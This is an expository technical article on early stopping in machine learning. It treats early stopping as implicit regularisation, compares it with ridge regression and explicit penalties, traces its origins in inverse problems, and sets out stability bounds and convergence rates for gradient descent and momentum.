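# Early stopping as implicit regularisation, and the choice among models along a training path

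## Early stopping, regularisation and the training path

Early stopping means ending the training of a machine-learning model before the training procedure finishes, or keeping a copy of the model from an earlier point. Its main purpose is to limit overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. It also saves computing time. Statisticians class it as a form of regularisation, a group of methods that keep a model from fitting its data too closely. The idea began in applied mathematics, decades before anyone trained a large neural network.

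### How training produces a path of models

A model, in this setting, is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. The training loss is a single number that measures how badly the model does on the training examples. In regression it is usually the average squared gap between the model's predictions and the recorded answers. Gradient descent lowers this number in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. With θₖ for the weights after k steps, L for the training loss and η for the step size, the rule is

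θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ).

The stopping time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. A thousand steps of size 0.01 and a hundred steps of size 0.1 both give a stopping time of 10, and if the steps are small enough, the two runs end at nearly the same weights. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the weights trace a smooth curve known as gradient flow. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2019) works with this curve because it has an exact formula in linear regression, and treats ordinary gradient descent as a simple numerical approximation to it. Engineers train large networks with stochastic gradient descent, a noisier method that estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples.

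A training run produces a new model after every step. The sequence of models from the initial weights to the last step is the training path, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point on it. Developers of large language models save many checkpoints. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo-3-7B has one for roughly every 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of a run of about 6 trillion, or some 1,500 in total. Another open model, Apertus-8B, has one for about every 210 billion tokens.

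### Fitting the data and predicting well

The error that matters in use is the error on examples outside the training set. Practitioners estimate it on held-back data, which good practice divides into a validation set, used to choose among models such as checkpoints, and a test set, used only to judge the chosen model. Part of the best checkpoint's lead on the validation set is usually luck on those particular examples, so its validation score overstates how good it is.

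A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including wrongly labelled ones. Modern networks can do this easily. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave images completely random labels, and their networks still reached zero training error. The same happened when they replaced the images with random pixels. Random labels have no connection to the images, so a network cannot learn anything from such data that helps with new images. Yet the same networks, trained on the true labels, fit the training data and also predict well. A model can therefore interpolate without overfitting much. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this is awkward for the classical theory. A limit to simple functions, in effect, cannot be the reason the networks predict well, because networks with that limit would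 have had a high training error on the random labels.

A standard way to analyse error on new data is to split it into bias and variance. Imagine drawing a fresh training set many times over and training a model on each. Bias is the distance between the average of those models and the truth; variance is the scatter of the models around their average. An untrained model has no variance, since its weights do not depend on the data, but it usually has a large bias. Training trades one for the other. The formula that Ali and colleagues derive for linear regression shows the trade exactly, and it is simplest with a single weight whose true value is β. Let training start at zero, let s be the average squared size of the input, σ² the variance of the noise in the answers, and n the number of examples. The expected squared error of the weight at stopping time t is then

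β² e^(−2st) + (σ²/ns)(1 − e^(−st))².

The first term is the squared bias, which shrinks during training, and the second is the variance, which grows. With β = 1, s = 1 and σ²/n = 0.5, the error starts at 1, falls to one third at a stopping time of about 1.1, and then rises towards one half as training continues. If σ²/n is fifty times smaller, the error at the best stopping time is only about one per cent below the limit it approaches with further training. With no noise, the second term vanishes and longer training never increases the error, so noise is the only reason to stop early in this example.

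### Explicit penalties and implicit regularisation

The most familiar kind of regularisation adds an explicit penalty to the training objective, so that one minimises L(θ) + λg(θ) instead of L(θ). The penalty g is large for undesirable weights, and λ sets its strength. Ridge regression is linear regression with the sum of the squared weights as its penalty. The lasso instead penalises the sum of their absolute values, which tends to set many of them exactly to zero. The version of the ridge penalty used for neural networks is called weight decay.

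Implicit regularisation is a tendency towards some solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than the objective. The evidence that neural networks depend on it is partly an argument by elimination. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur and colleagues (2014) trained networks of increasing size with no explicit penalty. In one set of experiments, they randomised five per cent of the labels. Test error kept falling as the networks grew, even past the size at which they could fit every training example. The researchers noted that most weight settings that fit the data perfectly would predict terribly, so training could not have been picking one at random. They proposed that the optimisation was responsible. Zhang and colleagues reached a compatible view by studying explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, which they concluded may improve predictions but is "neither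 necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good ones. Neither result identifies the mechanism, and both leave open how much of the effect comes from the network's architecture.

Early stopping belongs on the implicit side, since it leaves the objective alone and changes only how long the optimiser works on it. The two sides still connect. At the weights where training halts, the loss usually still has a slope. If some penalty R has exactly the opposite slope at that point, so that

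∇R(θ) = −∇L(θ),

then the halted model is also a stationary point of L + R, just as if someone had trained with that penalty to completion. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, turn this observation into a measuring method: they take the weights of a trained model and solve for the penalty, within a chosen family, that best cancels the remaining gradient. Applied to early-stopped gradient descent in linear regression, the method recovers the quadratic weight penalty that theory predicts. A good match of slopes is weaker evidence than it may seem, though. The researchers caution that it does not by itself establish that retraining with the estimated penalty would lead back to the original model.

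### Where training ends, and what lies on the way

Discussions of implicit regularisation often merge the questions of where training would end up if it ran forever and what the models along the way are like.

In linear regression with more weights than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent converges to the one nearest its starting point, which is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights if the run starts at zero. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof of this well-known result. The starting point and the geometry of the steps determine the solution, without any penalty on the weights.

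Classification behaves differently. Logistic regression predicts the probability of each of two classes, and when a linear rule can separate the training examples perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the weights then grow without limit while their direction converges to that of the rule with the widest margin between the classes. Endless training therefore has no limiting model, and the predicted probabilities drift towards 0 and 1 whether or not the labels are that predictable. This damages calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and true frequencies. It also raises excess risk, the expected error on new data minus that of the best possible model in the class. For noisy data and more weights than examples, Wu and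 colleagues prove that the excess risk, measured by the logistic loss, grows to infinity with endless training, but that at a well-chosen finite stopping time it shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. Their stopping time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem establishes that good models exist on the path but doesn't provide a way to find them.

Ridge regression with an infinite penalty and gradient flow with no training time both return zero weights. The two also reach the same solution as the penalty vanishes and the training time becomes unlimited. Ali and colleagues point out that no pairing of penalty strengths with stopping times makes them agree everywhere between these extremes, although a simple pairing brings them close. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (2025) makes a similar comparison for a toy neural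 network in which a product of trained numbers replaces each ordinary weight. In this network, the average of the weights over the training path corresponds to the sequence of lasso solutions, with a finite stopping time matching a non-zero penalty. The weights at any one moment do not have this correspondence.

The middle of the path also matters in practice because real runs stop when the budget ends. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), which considers machine learning in physics, treats the training trajectory of such runs as part of the estimator, the procedure that turns data into a model. On this view, the length of a run is a statistical decision as well as an engineering one.

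### Origins

The idea comes from inverse problems, where one tries to recover a cause from indirect measurements, such as a sharp signal from a blurred recording. Many of these problems are ill-posed, meaning that a tiny error in the measurements can produce a very large error in the answer. Clason (2020), in the lecture notes *Regularization of Inverse Problems*, traces the iterative method to Lawrence Landweber, who in 1951 proposed solving such problems by repeated small corrections. In modern terms, Landweber's iteration is gradient descent on the squared difference between predicted and measured data. In 1963 Andrei Tikhonov introduced the explicit alternative, a penalty on the squared size of the solution. Strand (1974), in *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration*, generalised Landweber's method and worked out how it responds to each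 component of a problem and how to control that response. Ali and colleagues date early stopping in applied mathematics to this work.

Clason also shows why a user of the method must stop iterating. The mismatch with the measured data falls at every step, but the distance to the true solution is certain to fall only while the mismatch exceeds twice the noise level. After that, the distance eventually starts to rise because the iteration has begun to reproduce the noise. Mathematicians call this pattern semiconvergence, and the one-weight example above shows it on a smaller scale.

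Neural-network researchers found the same pattern by experiment. In *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, Morgan and Bourlard (1989) generated 64 noisy points in 16 classes, trained networks of different sizes on them, and checked each network every 100 passes on a second noisy copy of the points. On the less noisy version of the task, a network with 128 hidden units classified 40.5% of the second copy correctly after 5,000 passes but only 28.1% after 10,000, while its training score rose from 47.2% to 91.1%. A network with 8 hidden units lost about one percentage point on the second copy. In a speech-recognition task with almost 27,000 training patterns, they halted training once the held-out score stopped improving, and a network with ten times as many weights as the best one scored only 3.1 percentage points lower. They reported no speech run without this rule,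 so the result only suggests that early stopping helped the larger network. The paper uses "test set" and "validation set" in the opposite of today's senses.

Theory for early stopping in neural networks followed, at first only for linear models. Baldi and Chauvin (1991), in *Temporal Evolution of Generalization During Learning in Linear Networks*, showed that under simple assumptions, with small enough initial weights, the validation error has a single minimum and so there is one best stopping time. Dodier (1995), in *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks*, studied the effect of a small validation set. The usual rule is to stop training when the validation error stops falling, and at that point the gradients of the training and validation errors are perpendicular. Dodier fixed one training set of 20 examples and drew 1,000 random validation sets of the same size. The rule stopped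 training somewhere along the path in 701 cases. In 288, the validation error rose from the start, so the rule returned the untrained weights, and in 11 it never rose. The most probable stopping point was the best one regardless of the validation set's size, but with a small set the actual stopping points were scattered around it, which reduced accuracy.

Dodier doubted that linear results would carry over directly to nonlinear networks, where the outcome depends on the initial weights and on the path that training takes through weight space. That dependence raises three questions about any training run. How does a short run limit what a model can fit, and when does that help? How do the models along one path differ, including those with nearly the same score? Which of them are equally acceptable, given a stated tolerance for how much worse than the best a model may be?

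## How a short run limits what a model can fit

Gradient descent fits some patterns in the data quickly and others very slowly, so a short run ends with the fast patterns fitted and the slow ones barely started. We can show this exactly for linear regression, because its whole training path has a formula. A second body of theory, on algorithmic stability, measures how much one training example can change the finished model.

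### Fast and slow directions

Put the inputs of the n training examples in the rows of a matrix X and the recorded answers in a vector y. With weights β and the training loss ‖y − Xβ‖²/2n, gradient flow changes the weights at the rate

dβ/dt = Xᵀ(y − Xβ)/n.

Each weight's rate of change depends on the other weights, but using the eigenvectors of XᵀX/n as coordinates removes this dependence. These eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of inputs. The eigenvalue s of a direction is the average squared size of the inputs along it, which is their variance if they average to zero. For example, people's heights and arm spans, measured from their averages, nearly always rise and fall together. The variance is therefore large along the direction in which both increase and small along the direction in which one increases while the other decreases.

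Along one direction, let ŵ be the coefficient that fits the training data best and w(t) the coefficient at time t. The equation for this direction alone is

dw/dt = s(ŵ − w).

The coefficient moves towards ŵ at a speed proportional to the remaining gap and to the variance. From a start at zero, the solution is

w(t) = (1 − e^(−st)) ŵ.

By time t, gradient flow has fitted a share 1 − e^(−st) of ŵ along a direction with variance s. The coefficient reaches half of ŵ at time 0.69/s and 95% at time 3/s, so a direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as long. If a direction has no variance, its coefficient stays at zero.

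Ridge regression minimises ‖y − Xβ‖²/n + λ‖β‖². Setting the slope of this objective to zero gives s(ŵ − w) = λw in each direction, so ridge fits a share s/(s + λ) of ŵ. Ali and colleagues compare ridge with gradient flow by setting λ = 1/t, which makes ridge's share st/(1 + st). Both shares depend on s and t only through st, and both are close to st when it is small, so the two methods agree early in training.

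| Variance s | Gradient flow, t = 10 | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | Gradient flow, t = 100 | Ridge, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 90.9% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 63.2% | 50.0% | 99.995% | 90.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 63.2% | 50.0% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% |

At t = 10, gradient flow has almost completely fitted the direction with s = 1 but less than a tenth of the direction with s = 0.01. By t = 100 it has fitted 63% of the weaker direction. Ridge separates strong from weak directions less sharply, and at λ = 0.1 it leaves 9% of the strongest one unfitted. Ordinary gradient descent with step size η fits a share 1 − (1 − ηs)^k after k steps. With s = 1 and 1,000 steps of size 0.01, this share is 99.996%, almost the same as for gradient flow.

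The sum of the shares over all directions is the effective number of parameters, a standard measure of how flexibly a linear method can fit its training answers. A model with 100 weights, one direction of variance 1 and 99 directions of variance 0.01 has about 10 effective parameters at t = 10 and about 64 at t = 100. Stopping at t = 10 therefore limits the model to about a tenth of the flexibility that its 100 weights allow.

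An exact identity connects the two shares. Jolakoski (2026), in *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting*, credits it to Tibshirani. Suppose someone stops gradient flow at a random time, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, and averages the resulting models over many draws. The average share is

∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt)(1 − e^(−st)) dt = 1 − λ/(s + λ) = s/(s + λ),

which is the ridge share. Ridge regression is thus a blend of early-stopped models with an average stopping time of 1/λ, which accounts for the pairing λ = 1/t. The identity also shows why gradient flow always fits more than ridge under that pairing. The share 1 − e^(−st) rises ever more slowly as t grows, so its average over many times lies below its value at the average time.

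Jolakoski describes the same blend as the long-run average of a training run whose weights reset to zero at random times, on average λ times per unit of time. If the resets come at regular intervals T, the average share becomes 1 − (1 − e^(−sT))/(sT). Among schedules with independent random gaps between resets, only exponentially distributed gaps reproduce ridge at every variance.

### The penalty that a stopped model minimises

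Ali and colleagues also prove that every stopped model is the exact minimum of some penalised objective. In one direction, the proof amounts to finding the penalty strength q at which the ridge share s/(s + q) equals 1 − e^(−st). Solving for q gives

q = s/(e^(st) − 1).

To write this for all directions at once, let V be the matrix whose columns are the directions and S the diagonal matrix of their variances. The model at time t is then the only minimiser of

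‖y − Xβ‖²/n + βᵀQₜβ, with Qₜ = V S (exp(tS) − I)⁻¹ Vᵀ.

Ridge regression is the special case in which the penalty matrix is λ times the identity, so every direction gets the same penalty. With early stopping, the penalty is larger for directions with lower variance s. At t = 10, it is about 0.00005 for a direction with s = 1 and 0.095 for one with s = 0.01, and it approaches 1/t = 0.1 as s goes to zero. Stopping early therefore acts like a ridge penalty of 1/t on the weak directions and leaves the strong ones almost unpenalised. The matrix depends on the inputs and the stopping time but not on the answers, so one could compute it before seeing them.

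Ordinary gradient descent has its own version of the matrix, with q = s/((1 − ηs)^(−k) − 1) after k steps, provided the step size is below 1 divided by the largest variance. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) extends the equivalence to step sizes that change during training. All these results assume that the weights start at zero; from another starting point, the penalty would pull the weights towards that point.

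Statisticians often interpret a quadratic penalty as a prior, a probability distribution for the true weights before any data arrive. If the noise is normal with variance σ², the stopped model is the best estimate under a normal prior in which the coefficient of each direction has mean zero and variance (σ²/n)(e^(st) − 1)/s. This prior makes large coefficients likely only in high-variance directions. Ali and colleagues note that, therefore, no other method has an expected error at least as low as the stopped model's for every possible set of true weights and lower for some.

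### How far the error can stray from ridge

Two models with similar penalties could still differ in how well they recover the truth. To compare them, write b for the true coefficient in a direction. The expected squared error of the stopped model in that direction is the bias-variance formula from the single-weight example,

b² e^(−2st) + (σ²/ns)(1 − e^(−st))².

The error of ridge with λ = 1/t has the same form, with 1/(1 + st) in place of e^(−st) and st/(1 + st) in place of 1 − e^(−st). The comparison therefore needs only two inequalities, which hold for every x ≥ 0:

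e^(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x)

1 − e^(−x) ≤ 1.2985 · x/(1 + x)

By the first inequality, the squared bias of gradient flow never exceeds that of ridge. By the second, the variance of gradient flow is at most 1.2985² = 1.6862 times that of ridge. Summed over all directions, the total error is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge. Ali and colleagues found the constant 1.2985 by numerical maximisation. The maximum occurs near x = 1.8, where gradient flow fits 83% of a direction and ridge fits 64%. The error could approach 1.69 times that of ridge only if nearly all of it were variance from directions with st near 1.8.

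The bound holds at every stopping time, for any true weights and any inputs, provided that the linear model is correct and the noise is uncorrelated, with equal variance for every example. It also covers prediction error at the training inputs. For predictions at new inputs, the proof works only on average over true weights drawn from a distribution that favours no direction. Ali and colleagues do not know whether the bound holds there for each set of weights separately.

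Tuning each method to its own best setting narrows the gap. Averaged over true weights that favour no direction, the best stopped model has between 1 and 1.22 times the error of the best ridge model. The ratio of these averages can't fall below 1 when the weights and noise are normally distributed, because ridge with the right λ is then the best possible estimator. The same limit holds for other distributions, because the average errors of both methods depend only on means and variances. If the true weights favour some directions, the best stopped model can have lower error than the best ridge model.

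In simulations, the errors of the paired models were much closer than the theorems guarantee. With 500 examples and 1,000 independent normal features, the largest ratio between their errors along the path was 1.22, compared with a guaranteed maximum of 1.69, and the ratio between the two lowest errors was 1.004. When Ali and colleagues paired models by the size of their weights instead of by λ = 1/t, the errors differed by at most 0.5% along the entire path. They had no theory to explain why that pairing works so well.

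### One stopping time for many directions

The error formula also gives the best moment to stop. Write u = e^(−st) for the unfitted share and v = σ²/(ns) for the variance of a fully fitted coefficient. The error in one direction is b²u² + v(1 − u)². Its slope with respect to u is 2b²u − 2v(1 − u), which is zero at u = v/(b² + v). Converting back to time gives

t* = (1/s) ln(1 + b²ns/σ²).

The quantity b²ns/σ² is a signal-to-noise ratio. The best stopping time is zero if there is no signal. It grows without limit as the noise vanishes, but only logarithmically, so doubling the number of examples adds at most 0.69/s.

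In a single direction, the best ridge penalty, λ = σ²/(nb²), leaves the same share unfitted as the best stopping time and gives the same error, b²v/(b² + v). This penalty does not depend on s, but the best stopping time does. So if the true coefficients are equally large in every direction, one λ is best for all of them, but each direction has its own best stopping time.

All directions in a run share one stopping time, and the error this adds varies a good deal. Take two directions with s = 1 and s = 0.01, each with a true coefficient of 1, and let σ²/n = 0.01. Their best stopping times are 4.6 and 69. Stopping at 69 adds almost no error, since the error in the stronger direction rises only from 0.0099 to 0.0100. Fitting a direction for too long never raises its error above v, which is small where the variance is large.

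The conflict is more serious when a high-variance direction carries a strong signal and a low-variance direction carries mostly noise. If σ²/n = 0.1, and the first direction has s = 1 and b = 3 while the second has s = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the best stopping times are 4.5 and 0.4. The best single time is about 3.0, which gives a total error of 0.20, compared with 0.14 for separate stopping times. Ridge also requires a compromise, because its best penalties for the two directions differ. The calculation is harder with more directions, and Ali and colleagues report that they could not derive the best overall time. If the directions differ enough in speed, the total error can fall, rise and fall again.

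### Momentum

Most practical training adds momentum, in which each step includes a fraction of the previous one. Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022), in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, repeated the comparison with ridge for this method. In the limit of small steps, the weights move roughly like an object pulled by the gradient and slowed by friction. They measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the square root of the step size.

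An object that starts at rest under a steady pull covers a distance proportional to the square of the elapsed time. Early in training, momentum therefore fits a share of about st²/2, whereas plain gradient flow fits about st. Setting st²/2 equal to ridge's early share of s/λ gives t = √(2/λ), so a penalty of 0.1 corresponds to a time of √20 ≈ 4.5 with momentum and 10 with gradient flow. With friction at the critical value of 2√s, at which a coefficient approaches its target fastest without overshooting, momentum has fitted 93.7% of a direction with s = 1 and 7.5% of one with s = 0.01 by t = √20. Ridge with a penalty of 0.1 fits 90.9% and 9.1%.

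Wang and colleagues state that momentum's error is at most 1.54 times ridge's along the whole path, and between 1 and 1.035 times at the best tuning. The figure 1.54 is the square of 1.24, a constant they found numerically in the same way as Ali and colleagues found 1.2985. They assume that every direction has some variance, which rules out models with more weights than examples. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 500 features, the largest ratio was 1.11 for momentum and 1.37 for plain gradient flow.

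The theorem also allows any friction above the critical value, which is too broad a condition. With s = 1 and friction of 10, its formula leaves 37% of the direction unfitted at t = 10, while ridge leaves 2%. No factor close to 1.54 can cover that difference. The comparison is sound in the simulations, where the friction was set separately for each direction, just above its critical value. Ordinary momentum uses one setting for all directions, so it damps the weak ones far more heavily than the analysis of the simulations suggests.

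### Other losses and neural networks

Outside least squares there is no exact formula for the path, but a general limit still applies. Gradient flow moves the weights at a speed equal to the length of the gradient, and it lowers the loss at a rate equal to the square of that length. From these two facts it follows that

(distance travelled)² ≤ t × (fall in the loss).

This holds for any smooth loss, including a neural network's. A classifier with ten equally frequent classes typically starts with a loss of about 2.3, and the loss cannot go below zero, so the weights can move a distance of at most 4.8 by t = 10. A short run can therefore reach only models close to its starting point.

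Paik and colleagues prove a statement in the other direction for convex losses, which have no local minima other than the global one. They assume a limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change, a sufficiently small step size and, in the simplest case, a start at zero. If f is the training loss and z is any alternative set of weights, the model θ at stopping time t satisfies

f(θ) ≤ f(z) + ‖z‖²/2t.

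The stopped model thus fits the training data nearly as well as any model with small weights. A model with large weights may fit much better, and training needs more time to match it. A stronger form of the inequality relates the stopped model to ridge regularisation. With λ = 1/t, the stopped model's value of f(θ) + (λ/4)‖θ‖² lies between the minimum of the loss with a ridge penalty of strength λ/4 and the minimum with a penalty of strength λ. This holds for logistic regression as well as least squares. It compares only objective values, so the stopped and ridge models could still have quite different weights.

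In neural networks, the matching penalty need not resemble ridge. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) studies diagonal linear networks, the toy models already compared with the lasso. In its experiments, the weights at each stopping time are close to the solutions for an explicit penalty whose shape depends on the initial weights. When matched by training error, the stopped weights and the penalised solutions were about equally far from the true weights.

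*Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) penalises the square of the length of the training path. Under gradient flow, training with this penalty follows the same path but stops at a finite point on it, without using a validation set. The equivalence with early stopping is exact, but it follows almost directly from the definition of the penalty. Because the penalty depends on the path that training took, it cannot be used to rank two arbitrary sets of weights, unlike a ridge penalty.

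### Estimating the penalty from trained models

When theory does not supply a penalty, one can try to measure it. The gradient-matching method of Rudoler and colleagues looks for the penalty whose slope cancels the remaining slope of the loss. They tested it on early-stopped least squares, where the penalty was already known, generating 1,000 examples with 10 features and stopping gradient descent after 500 steps. The penalty matrix that Ali and colleagues predict for this case has 55 free entries. One trained model supplies only 10 equations, one for each weight, so a single run cannot determine the matrix.

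The researchers recovered the predicted penalty matrix from ten runs on ten separate data sets, which gave them enough equations. With a single run, they allowed only a diagonal matrix, which has 10 entries. The resulting penalty differed from the prediction, but training to completion with it produced exactly the same weights as stopping early. Many different penalties can therefore produce the same trained model, so reproducing that model does not show that the penalty is the right one.

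They also fitted a single ridge strength at successive points of the run, and it decayed towards zero as training continued, as the theory predicts. The features in this experiment were independent and the examples plentiful, so all directions had variances of roughly 0.8 to 1.2. The test therefore provides little evidence about data with both very strong and very weak directions, where early stopping and ridge differ most.

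For neural networks, the evidence is less favourable. Rudoler and colleagues applied the ridge estimate to handwritten-digit classifiers trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The best ridge penalty accounted for only a small part of the remaining slope. When they replaced dropout with that penalty and retrained, the new models did not match the test performance of the originals. For comparison, they could train the same network without dropout. Early stopping in a deep network would need a similar check, which the least-squares result does not provide.

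### The influence of a single example

The second account of early stopping compares two runs on training sets that differ in one example. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for any two such sets, the expected losses of the two trained models differ by at most ε on every possible new example. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) uses this definition to show that short runs of stochastic gradient descent cannot overfit much.

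Stability limits the gap between training error and error on new data. Suppose one training example is replaced with a fresh one and the model is retrained. The old example is new data for the retrained model, so the expected gap equals the average change in loss on that example. If no replacement can change the loss by more than ε, the expected gap is at most ε.

The theorem for convex losses makes two further assumptions about the loss on each example. Its slope is at most L everywhere, and the slope itself changes at a rate of at most B. If every step size is at most 2/B, stochastic gradient descent is uniformly stable with

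ε ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of the step sizes).

The sum of the step sizes is the stopping time t, so the bound is 2L²t/n. Hardt and colleagues prove it by comparing the two runs step by step, with the same random choices of examples. In most steps, both runs draw an example that the two training sets share, and a small enough gradient step on a convex loss never moves the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n, the runs draw the example that differs, and the distance between the weights can then grow by at most 2L times the step size. Summing the expected growth over all steps gives an expected distance of at most 2Lt/n, and multiplying by L bounds the expected difference in loss. The same reasoning works for full-batch gradient descent, where the altered example has weight 1/n in every gradient.

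With L = 1 and 10,000 examples, the gap between training loss and loss on new data is at most 0.002 at a stopping time of 10 and 0.02 at a stopping time of 100. The number of weights does not appear in the bound. The theorem also limits how fast a model can memorise. If the labels are random and a model's loss on new data is 0.5 higher than its training loss, its run must have lasted at least 2,500 units of time.

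An untrained model has no gap between training and test loss, but its training loss is high, so Hardt and colleagues add the bounds on the gap and on the training loss. By the inequality of Paik and colleagues, the training loss is at most D²/2t above its minimum, where D is the distance from the starting point to the best-fitting weights. Adding the stability bound on the gap gives D²/2t + 2L²t/n, which is smallest at t = D√n/2L. With D = L = 1 and 10,000 examples, this time is 50, and the model's expected loss on new data exceeds the best achievable by at most 0.02. The best time grows with the square root of n, much faster than the logarithm in the formula for a single direction. The stability bound must hold for even the worst convex problem, so it is a poor guide to when a particular run should end.

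Adding a ridge penalty (λ/2)‖β‖² to the objective can make the bound independent of how long training runs. When two runs have training sets that differ in one example, each small step on a shared example brings them closer together, which offsets the separation caused by the example that differs. Hardt and colleagues prove that the bound is then 2L²/(λn). This has the same form as the bound for an unpenalised run that ends at t = 1/λ, although the penalty also changes L.

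Squared error violates one of the assumptions because its slope grows without limit as the prediction gets worse. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, drop the limit on the slope, but they bound the average effect of replacing an example instead of the worst case. Their bound contains the sum of the training losses along the path, so it is smaller if the run reaches low loss quickly.

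They also show that momentum weakens stability by a factor of at most 1/(1 − m)^(3/2), where m is the fraction of the previous step that carries over. This is about 32 for the common choice m = 0.9. In runs with hundreds of passes over the data, the factor in their bound falls to about 1/(1 − m), or 10, and momentum lengthens the effective step by the same factor. Most of the apparent instability therefore comes from the model moving further in the same number of steps. Earlier researchers had constructed a convex problem on which one form of momentum, with exact gradients, magnifies the effect of a changed example exponentially as training continues. Lei and colleagues point out that this is a worst case, and that their average measure grows no faster than a power of the number of steps.

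Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a gradient step can push two runs apart even when both use the same example. Hardt and colleagues still obtain a bound if the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the step size at step k is at most c/k for a constant c. Their proof works because the altered example usually first appears after many steps, when the steps are small. With c, L and B all equal to 1, 10,000 examples and five passes over the data, the gap is at most 0.06. With c equal to 10, the bound is 2.7, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. Training runs for large networks rarely shrink their steps as fast as 1/k, so the theorem does not cover most of them.

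## Stopping early compared with an explicit penalty

In linear regression, early stopping predicts about as well as ridge regression if the true weights favour no direction. Otherwise, early stopping can be much better than ridge and is never worse by more than a constant factor. In classification, a model stopped early and one trained with an explicit penalty differ less from each other than either does from a model trained to the end.

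### When the signal lies in strong directions

Gradient flow and ridge differ most in directions that both have nearly finished fitting. At time t, gradient flow leaves a share e^(−st) unfitted along a direction with variance s, and ridge with λ = 1/t leaves 1/(1 + st). When st = 10, the shares are 0.005% and 9%. As t grows, the bias of gradient flow falls exponentially, while that of ridge falls only polynomially. This is because ridge is equivalent to averaging over gradient flow models stopped at random times, an identity Jolakoski uses. About a tenth of those times are shorter than a tenth of the mean stopping time, and the models stopped that early leave the average underfitted even when the mean is long.

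Slow decay is costly when the signal is strong in a few directions and the rest hold mostly noise. Suppose one direction has s = 1 and a true coefficient of 1, and 1,000 directions have s = 0.01 and no signal. Let σ²/n = 0.001. The expected prediction error at the training inputs is the squared error of each coefficient times the variance of its direction, summed over all directions. For gradient flow this gives

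e^(−2t) + 0.001(1 − e^(−t))² + (1 − e^(−0.01t))².

The best stopping time, about 3.9, leaves 2% of the signal unfitted, fits 4% of the noise in the weak directions and gives an error of 0.0028. The best ridge penalty, λ = 0.1, leaves 9% of the signal unfitted, fits 9% of that noise and gives an error of 0.0174, about six times as high. A smaller penalty would fit more of the signal but also more of the noise.

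Ridge can't outperform early stopping by as much. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, prove that for any ridge penalty λ there is a stopping time at which the excess risk of gradient descent is at most a constant multiple of ridge's. That time is 1/λ, or zero when ridge predicts poorly. The theorem answers the question Ali and colleagues left open, because it covers predictions at new inputs and signals that are stronger in some directions. The constant depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and the distribution of the inputs, and it may exceed 1.69. The proof also needs more assumptions, namely that the linear model is correct and that the inputs are combinations of independent components without heavy tails.

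To measure how much better early stopping can be, Wu and colleagues study problems in which the variance of the i-th direction falls as i^(−a). A second number, r, controls where the signal can lie by requiring the sum of s^(1−2r)b² over all directions to stay below a fixed limit, where s is the variance in each direction and b is the true coefficient. At r = 0.5 this limits only the size of the true weights. A larger r requires smaller coefficients in low-variance directions, while a smaller r allows more signal there. The table gives the rates at which the worst-case excess risk shrinks for a = 2, with each method tuned as well as possible. The middle column leaves out logarithmic factors.

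| Signal, r | Ridge | One pass of stochastic gradient descent | Stopped gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | n^(−0.29) | n^(−0.20) | n^(−0.29) |
| 0.5 | n^(−0.67) | n^(−0.67) | n^(−0.67) |
| 2 | n^(−0.80) | n^(−0.89) | n^(−0.89) |

No method can improve on the rates in the last column across a whole class of such problems. Ridge matches them up to r = 1, but beyond that its rate stops improving as the signal becomes more concentrated, which statisticians call saturation. At r = 2, cutting the excess risk to a tenth takes about 18 times as many examples with ridge and about 13 times with stopped gradient descent. The stopping time that achieves the rates in the last column is n^(a/(1+2ar)), so choosing it requires knowing a and r.

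### One pass over the data

The middle column of the table shows a third method, stochastic gradient descent that uses each example for a single step. The step size and the number of examples, n, regularise the model. Stable training needs small steps, so the total training time in a single pass is at most proportional to n. Directions with variance far below 1/n therefore remain almost unfitted, which increases the error when they contain signal. Full-batch gradient descent can run for longer, which is why it does better in the first row.

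Wu and colleagues also constructed problems in which a single pass does better. One direction has variance n^(−0.9) and contains the whole signal. At least n² other directions contain no signal and have a total variance of about 1. With so many weak directions, each example has an almost unique pattern along them, so a model can fit an example's answer partly through this pattern instead of through the direction that all examples share.

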